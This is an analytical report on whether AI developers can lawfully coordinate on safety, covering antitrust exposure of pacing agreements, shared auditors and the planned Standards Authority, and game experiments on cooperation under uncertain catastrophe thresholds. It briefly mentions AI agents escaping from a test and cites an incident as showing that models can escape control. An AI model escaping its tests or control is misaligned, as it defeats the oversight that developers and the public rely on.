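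Self-regulators can get stronger protection if a government agency supervises them under a statute. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that stockbrokers could not be sued under antitrust law for fixing their commissions through the New York Stock Exchange, because Congress had given the Securities and Exchange Commission power over those rates. In an earlier case, however, the exchange had cut off a non-member's telephone lines without a hearing, and the Court allowed the antitrust claim because no agency reviewed such decisions.

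According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, in July 2026. A watchdog backed by statute might have had this protection, but the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would not if the companies launch it alone. Informal encouragement from the White House isn't enough either. In 1940 oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices, and the Supreme Court said that this gave them no immunity.

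### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Its examples include agreements to limit production, technical development or investment, and a pacing agreement comes close to fitting that description. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that European enforcers can act against an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement.

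Article 101 also contains an exemption. Companies must show that their agreement:

1. improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
2. gives consumers a fair share of the benefit;
3. imposes only restrictions that are indispensable;
4. does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

Two decisions by the European Commission, which enforces this law, suggest how it might treat AI companies. One, published in 2000, exempted an agreement by washing machine manufacturers to stop making their least efficient models. The Commission counted the environmental benefit as well as customers' savings on electricity, and the manufacturers went on competing in other ways.

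In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler on diesel cars. The three had held technical meetings about exhaust cleaning and agreed, in effect, not to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. A pacing agreement between AI developers would have a public purpose, as the washing machine agreement did, but it would restrict technical development, as the carmakers' agreement did. The third condition would probably be the hardest to meet, because the AI developers would have to show that nothing milder than a joint slowdown would have worked.

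### From test methods to speed limits

The following ranking is an inference from these rules, since nobody has tested most of these arrangements between AI companies in court.

| Form of shared oversight | Legal risk | Main concern | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test methods | Low | Large companies design a test that suits their own products | Let outsiders help to write it, and publish the reasons |
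| Incident sharing | Low | Reports disclose business plans | Share only the technical details |
| Common auditor | Moderate | The auditor passes secrets between rivals | Separate teams and limited reports |
| Refusing to deal with non-members | High | A boycott drives out competitors | Objective criteria and a right of appeal |
| Agreed limit on training or release | Highest | Companies jointly restrict output | Have the government set the limit |

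Incident sharing has the clearest official support. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 statement in which the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By analogy, an AI company could tell its rivals which software flaw its agents used to escape from a test, but it should not tell them when the model involved will go on sale.

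A shared auditor will see plans like these at every company it inspects. Mayer Brown reports that two American appeals courts ruled in cases about software that recommends prices, and both focused on whether the software pooled competitors' private data. The comparison is loose because an auditor doesn't recommend prices, but an auditor that used what it learned at OpenAI when advising Anthropic could create a similar problem.

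Boycotts are riskier because they directly harm someone outside the agreement. In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a complaint from a gas heater manufacturer. A trade association had refused to approve its heater, and the association's member utilities would not supply gas to unapproved appliances. The Court held that this could be illegal per se. AI companies would invite the same complaint if they persuaded cloud providers not to rent chips to developers that refused an audit. This risk makes schemes harder to design, because penalties for outsiders are one of the few ways to stop free riding.

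Benefits that only members receive can also raise questions under competition law. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter by the commentator aicentral, discusses Project Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic set up to find security holes in critical infrastructure. Its members get access to a powerful model that outsiders can't use. An April 2026 article in ProMarket argued that this exclusive access could violate section 1.

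#### Why a speed limit looks like a cartel

Suppose four AI companies each spend $20 billion a year on training because any company that spent less would lose customers to the others. If all four agree to spend $10 billion, each saves $10 billion and none falls behind. Their subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. An oil cartel similarly profits when its members pump less, but its gain comes from higher prices.

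The four companies would save this money whether or not the slowdown prevented a disaster, so a judge couldn't infer an honest motive from their unanimous agreement. In Gan's model, a common speed rule greatly reduces risk, and Gan argues for distinguishing limits on research from agreements on prices or output. But the model doesn't include prices or customer demand, and Gan says the paper doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

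Checking compliance creates a second problem because companies that are pacing need prompt news of their rivals' progress, as members of a cartel do. A company that knows its rival's next model is six months away can delay its own release or a price cut without losing customers. The auditor could reveal less by reporting only whether each company had stayed under the limit, but this would still help enforce the agreement, so it would not make an illegal limit legal.

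### Does the law deter useful cooperation?

In an early and detailed study from 2021, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined forms of cooperation between AI developers under European competition law, such as sharing windfall profits or assisting a rival instead of racing it. They found that some could conflict with the law and suggested ways to reduce the conflict. If they are right, a company might avoid a useful scheme even though it would probably win in court, because a ruling could take years.

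American companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors. According to aicentral, the Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one when the newsletter appeared.

Private lawsuits add to the risk. On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accept a company's right to slow down on its own but say that an agreement between companies to slow down reduces the value of their subscriptions. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 a month in value,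 the damages would be $240 million a year, or $720 million after tripling.

The evidence in the complaint looks thin. The plaintiffs rely on the public support that rival executives gave Amodei on the day his essay appeared, but agreeing that an industry should slow down isn't the same as agreeing to slow down. They also cite the July open letter by AI employees, but American law generally protects companies and people who lobby for government action, even when that action would reduce competition. The court doesn't seem to have ruled by December, but other companies will have noticed that defending the case costs money.

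There is a good case that companies sometimes use antitrust as an excuse to avoid shared oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and four companies took part in METR's joint assessment, all without an antitrust exemption. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Competition law also doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model or giving evaluators full access, so it can't explain why OpenAI restricted whom Apollo could interview. The excuse is weakest for oversight that a company can arrange by itself, but a joint limit on development speed does carry a real legal risk.

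### Who writes the standards?

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has a different concern, that the large AI companies might be asking for rules that would keep new competitors out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September, as quoted by Mondaq. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has commercial reasons to oppose the plan.

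Standards can favour large companies without anyone intending it. An audit that costs $20 million is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Basing audit fees on company size or exempting small developers would remove much of this disadvantage.

Open models are a harder problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run and modify them and nobody can recall them. A rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would have a sound safety reason, but it would also ban open models and remove some of the cheapest competition that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic face. A court would find it hard to tell which of these effects the rule's drafters wanted.

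The planned Standards Authority will have to deal with this question from the start. 李 reports that the authority would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, but if their models become capable enough, they could later face standards that three of their competitors wrote without them. Giving them votes on the rules, or at least a right to appeal to people whom the founders don't control, would make the authority easier to defend, though it might also slow agreement on strict rules.

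### The position in late 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for AI companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he acknowledged some of this would be "legally challenging" and need government support. He suggested that the government could mediate, or issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Holland & Knight, the companies might limit computing power for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver for conversations would not obviously cover an agreement to adopt such limits.

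OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. In *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, Koenig (2026) reported on October 7 that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. These positions are compatible, since discussing safety is much less risky than agreeing to slow down.

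Congress has considered a limited antitrust exemption. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relays a Bloomberg report on a proposal by senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. It is unclear whether that exemption survived. Even if it did, the proposal as Bloomberg described it covers sharing information, not a joint limit on training.

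Enforcers have mostly said existing law is enough. Ferguson stressed that he was giving a personal opinion. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, offered to meet any AI company with a concern, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. None of these statements settles whether a pacing agreement counts as legitimate safety work.

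Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. They can also ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred such guidance to an exemption. One expert, citing the engineers' case, doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition. The experts were a small, invited group and the Chamber is a business lobby, so their answers don't necessarily represent the profession.

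A favourable letter would lower the risk of a government lawsuit, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. An exemption passed by Congress could protect companies from both, if it were written to do so. Neither the letter nor the exemption would protect them from the European Commission, which does not seem to have taken a public position on AI pacing agreements.

The founders of the Standards Authority do not appear to have said how it will comply with competition law, or whether they have asked for a review letter. If the Authority sticks to test methods, incident guidelines and auditor qualifications, most of its work will fall in the safer half of the table. The White House Accord has a similar gap, and Gan notes that its signatories' regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns.

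Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by setting a speed limit itself, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with their rivals. The limit would then no longer be voluntary, however. Amodei moved toward legislation in November, when he published a second essay proposing principles for AI laws.

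## How far do these findings carry over to AI companies?

Most of the evidence that people will accept common rules comes from students playing games for small sums. The leaders of AI companies make decisions that involve billions of dollars and, by their own account, a possible catastrophe. They also decide on behalf of organisations, and nobody can tell them exactly where the danger begins.

### An experiment on racing

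Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to the companies' situation, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them. Each player ran a company in a race for "technological supremacy" and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average.

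Each round paid the same amounts as in the models from Han's group, so Unsafe always earned more immediately. The winner also got a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. Anyone who won or tied then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds faced a 20% risk.

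The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

The data did not support the main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players chose no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

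The payoffs may explain why the higher maximum made no difference. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 points each. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins outright and earns 110.4 points, before accounting for the risk of a setback. That risk is 6.7% if the maximum is 60%, and 10% if it is 90%. The player can therefore expect about 103 points with the lower maximum and 99 with the higher one, so the incentive to switch is almost the same.

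Players chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, but the researchers added that version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference in choices was no longer statistically clear in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk.

After their predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. In one regression, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. Another model, which accounted for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gave a smaller estimate that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

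The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was significant only when the regression also included players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates link being ahead to slightly more Unsafe choices. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they did not plan these analyses in advance and that the associations do not establish cause and effect.

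The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players could not sign an agreement, pay for a monitor or penalise a rival, so the experiment tested how people race, not whether they would accept oversight. It does give a reason for caution about relying on transparency, because players chose Unsafe more than half the time even though they saw every choice their rival made.

A shared disaster, like the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, would change the incentives. A company's own restraint would protect it less than a player's did in the experiment, because a rival could still cause the disaster. But the company would gain more from an agreement that restrained them both. An experiment that added a shared risk and let players vote for a monitor would be much more informative about shared oversight.

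### Companies instead of individuals

In most of the experiments on common rules, each player decided alone, whereas companies decide through executives and boards. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, combined 130 comparisons from games in which the two sides' interests partly conflicted. They found that groups generally competed more with each other than individuals did, and attributed this to groups' greater fear and greed.

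The gap was larger when group members had to reach a joint decision, when participants could communicate freely and when the conflict of interest was severe. AI companies meet all three conditions. The communication result doesn't necessarily mean that talking makes groups more hostile, since individuals may benefit from it more.

The gap in cooperation between individuals and groups was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate than when they had it always cooperate. Groups may therefore exploit a rival that cooperates whatever they do, but hold back if they expect it to retaliate. If companies behave like these groups, laboratory results from individuals probably overstate how much companies would cooperate without enforcement.

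However, a company with a powerful chief executive may behave more like an individual than a committee does. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Four boards could hardly have negotiated an agreement that quickly. Publicly supporting a slowdown was also much easier than adopting a binding limit, which would need approval from more people.

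Business experience does not seem to make people more selfish. Deversi and Kocher had a company's employees play a modified public goods game. The employees cooperated at high levels and, as is usual in such games, matched others' contributions. Cooperative employees did not earn more at the company, but they received recognition and friendship. Holm, Nee and Opper (2020), in *Strategic Decisions*, found that chief executives of medium-sized firms in China cooperated more than comparable people did in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Both results are encouraging, but the participants gave up their own money, whereas a chief executive who gives up the company's profits has to justify this to shareholders.

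#### Higher stakes

Few experiments involve large sums. *The Economic Preferences of Cooperative Managers* (2019) reports high-stakes games with 196 Uruguayan managers and 92 students. The games measured trust, altruism, reciprocity, patience and attitudes to risk, but did not test whether managers would accept a common rule.

The British television show *Golden Balls* offers some evidence on what people do when more money is at stake. Two finalists each chose to split or steal a jackpot. If only one stole, that player took it all, and if both stole, neither got anything. Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler reported in 2012 that 53% of players chose to split, although the jackpots averaged over $20,000. Large sums evidently don't eliminate cooperation. But these players met once, in front of an audience, and a month's delay to a leading AI model could cost thousands of times as much.

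Anthropic's recent conduct is better evidence about stakes of that size. The company went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81.3 billion. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that it would delay its next flagship model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from expanding the models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January.

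A listed company can therefore restrain itself without a common rule, at least for a few weeks. How much Anthropic gave up is unclear, because smaller-scale research continued and some of the work protected its own models from theft. Amodei argued in the same essay that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and he did not present the delay as proof that voluntary action is enough.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

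Companies might cooperate more readily to avoid a disaster than to earn the ordinary returns in a public goods game. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that this depends on whether players know how much they must contribute to avoid the disaster.

In the experiment, 400 students in Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy and contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every contributed chip paid each group member €0.05, so even a €0.10 chip cost its buyer more than it returned to them. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

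When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, the obvious solution was for each to give 15, which cost each player €6. A player who gave nothing while the others gave 15 would save €6 but make everyone, including themselves, lose €15. Eight of the ten groups avoided the disaster.

In another version, players knew only that the threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely. Each extra chip within that range lowered the probability of disaster by one percentage point. This reduction was worth €0.15 to the player who bought the chip, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment, but the chip cost €1. The chip was worth €2 to all ten players together. The group therefore did best by contributing 200 chips, but each player did better by leaving the expensive chips to others.

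All ten groups in this version, where the threshold was unknown, suffered the disaster. They contributed about 77 chips on average, and only one group contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding it, a chance of 7%. These players had proposed higher targets than the players who knew the threshold, averaging 166 chips compared with 152. But 82% of them gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2% of the players who knew the threshold. If AI companies are in a similar position, ambitious public statements about slowing down are poor evidence of what they will do.

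By contrast, all ten groups avoided the loss when players knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. AI companies may therefore be able to cooperate even if they disagree about how bad a disaster would be, but disagreement about what would trigger it is a more serious obstacle.

#### How precise must the warning be?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow the range has to be. If every other player contributes a fair share of the highest possible threshold, a selfish player will do so too only if

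$$Q_{\max}-Q_{\min} \le \frac{X}{c-b}$$

Here $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest possible thresholds, *X* is the loss from a disaster, *c* is the price of an expensive chip, and *b* is the amount every player receives for each chip. With their numbers, the limit is 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

They compared five ranges, all centred on 150. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results, so both sets probably come from the same groups.

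| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down between the second and third rows, as the formula predicts. Even a range of 20 chips around an average of 150 was too wide.

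Each group in those experiments contributed only once, while companies can adjust as they learn more. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and would lose 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, but some of these received an unexpected warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range.

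| Information about the threshold | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 halfway | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 halfway | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance, because there were only ten groups in each version. Only 20% of groups that received the precise warning contributed the $132 needed to be completely safe, although that was just $22 from each player.

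#### No known threshold for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI model must be before it could cause a catastrophe. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up progress. Incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face show that models can escape control, but they provide little evidence of how much more capable models must become before they could do irreversible damage.

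Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that both firms can see the safety threshold and stop exactly on it. If each firm had its own estimate of the threshold, the less worried firm would look to its rival as if it were cheating. Pacing is therefore probably harder to sustain than their calculations imply.

The climate experiments may exaggerate the problem in some ways. AI risk may rise gradually instead of jumping at one point, in which case each bit of restraint would reduce it a little. Even with the widest range of possible thresholds, 36% of players gave ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Hurlstone and colleagues also note that people cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. AI companies might similarly take precautions that burden them little, such as outside tests that don't delay a release, and refuse more demanding ones.

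Rules can create a clear threshold where none exists naturally. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so that each country lost more by refusing to join than it could gain by free riding. They also cite an oil tanker treaty whose technical standards became more valuable to each country as others adopted them. For AI, a common limit on computing power could have the same effect if crossing it meant losing insurance or access to chips. Companies would know where the limit was, even if it was set at the wrong level.

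UA.News reports that on the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence. Flexibility makes sense while knowledge of the danger is improving, but a limit that companies can renegotiate as they approach it would bring back some of the uncertainty.

### A few unequal companies, and rivals abroad

Shared oversight is easier in some respects because there are few leading AI companies. A single auditor could examine all of them, and each company knows that its refusal would matter. But the companies start from unequal positions, so some have more reason than others to refuse a limit.

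Membership is harder to secure when some competitors are abroad. All six signatories of the White House Accord are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Chinese developers could free ride on American restraint and use the time to catch up, and an American standards body has little power over them.

Foreign competition weakens the case for restraint less if foreign developers are further behind. An American company with a lead of a year can accept Anthropic's six-week delay more easily than one with a lead of two months. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They cite proposals in which each country deters the other from racing by threatening to sabotage its data centres, but companies have no lawful equivalent. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that countries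 as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone.

### Comparing the conditions

Companies cannot yet learn much from the results of the White House Accord. On December 3, 2026, the signatories set dates to implement it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each aims to have an independent committee of its own board review compliance by January 31, 2027. In the experiments where players moved towards penalties, they could see within minutes what other groups had contributed and earned. AI companies may have to wait months for the first reviews, and may never see those of their rivals.

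Repeated votes helped players in the experiments accept rules, and AI companies can similarly keep revising voluntary commitments. But repetition helps only if participants can survive their early mistakes. Players who reject a good rule lose some money and vote again, but a catastrophe or an unbeatable lead could leave AI companies without another chance.

The table compares these conditions with the companies' position in December 2026. The third column gives the confidence in each judgement about AI companies, which is separate from the strength of the laboratory evidence.

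| Condition that favours adoption | Do AI companies meet it? | Confidence | Which way this pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated choice | Yes for now, but a disaster or a decisive lead could end it | High for now, low for later years | Towards adoption, if there is time to learn |
| Visible results | Mostly not; evaluators publish some findings, but companies can't compare shared schemes | High | Against |
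| Accurate monitoring | Probably for access and test dates; unclear for how dangerous a model is | Low | Towards simple rules, against penalties based on judgement |
| Cheap rules | Yes for common standards; no for limits on training | Moderate | Towards weak schemes, against strict ones |
| Benefits confined to members | No for a lower risk of catastrophe; partly for reputation | High | Against, unless members get something extra |
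| Credible penalties | No; the main penalty is bad publicity | High | Towards easy joining, against compliance |
| Few players in similar positions | Few, but unequal | High | Towards quick talks, against agreement on limits |
| All serious competitors included | No; Chinese developers are outside the main American plans | High on membership, low on how soon they could catch up | Against costly restraint |
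| A known danger point | No | High | Against costly restraint |
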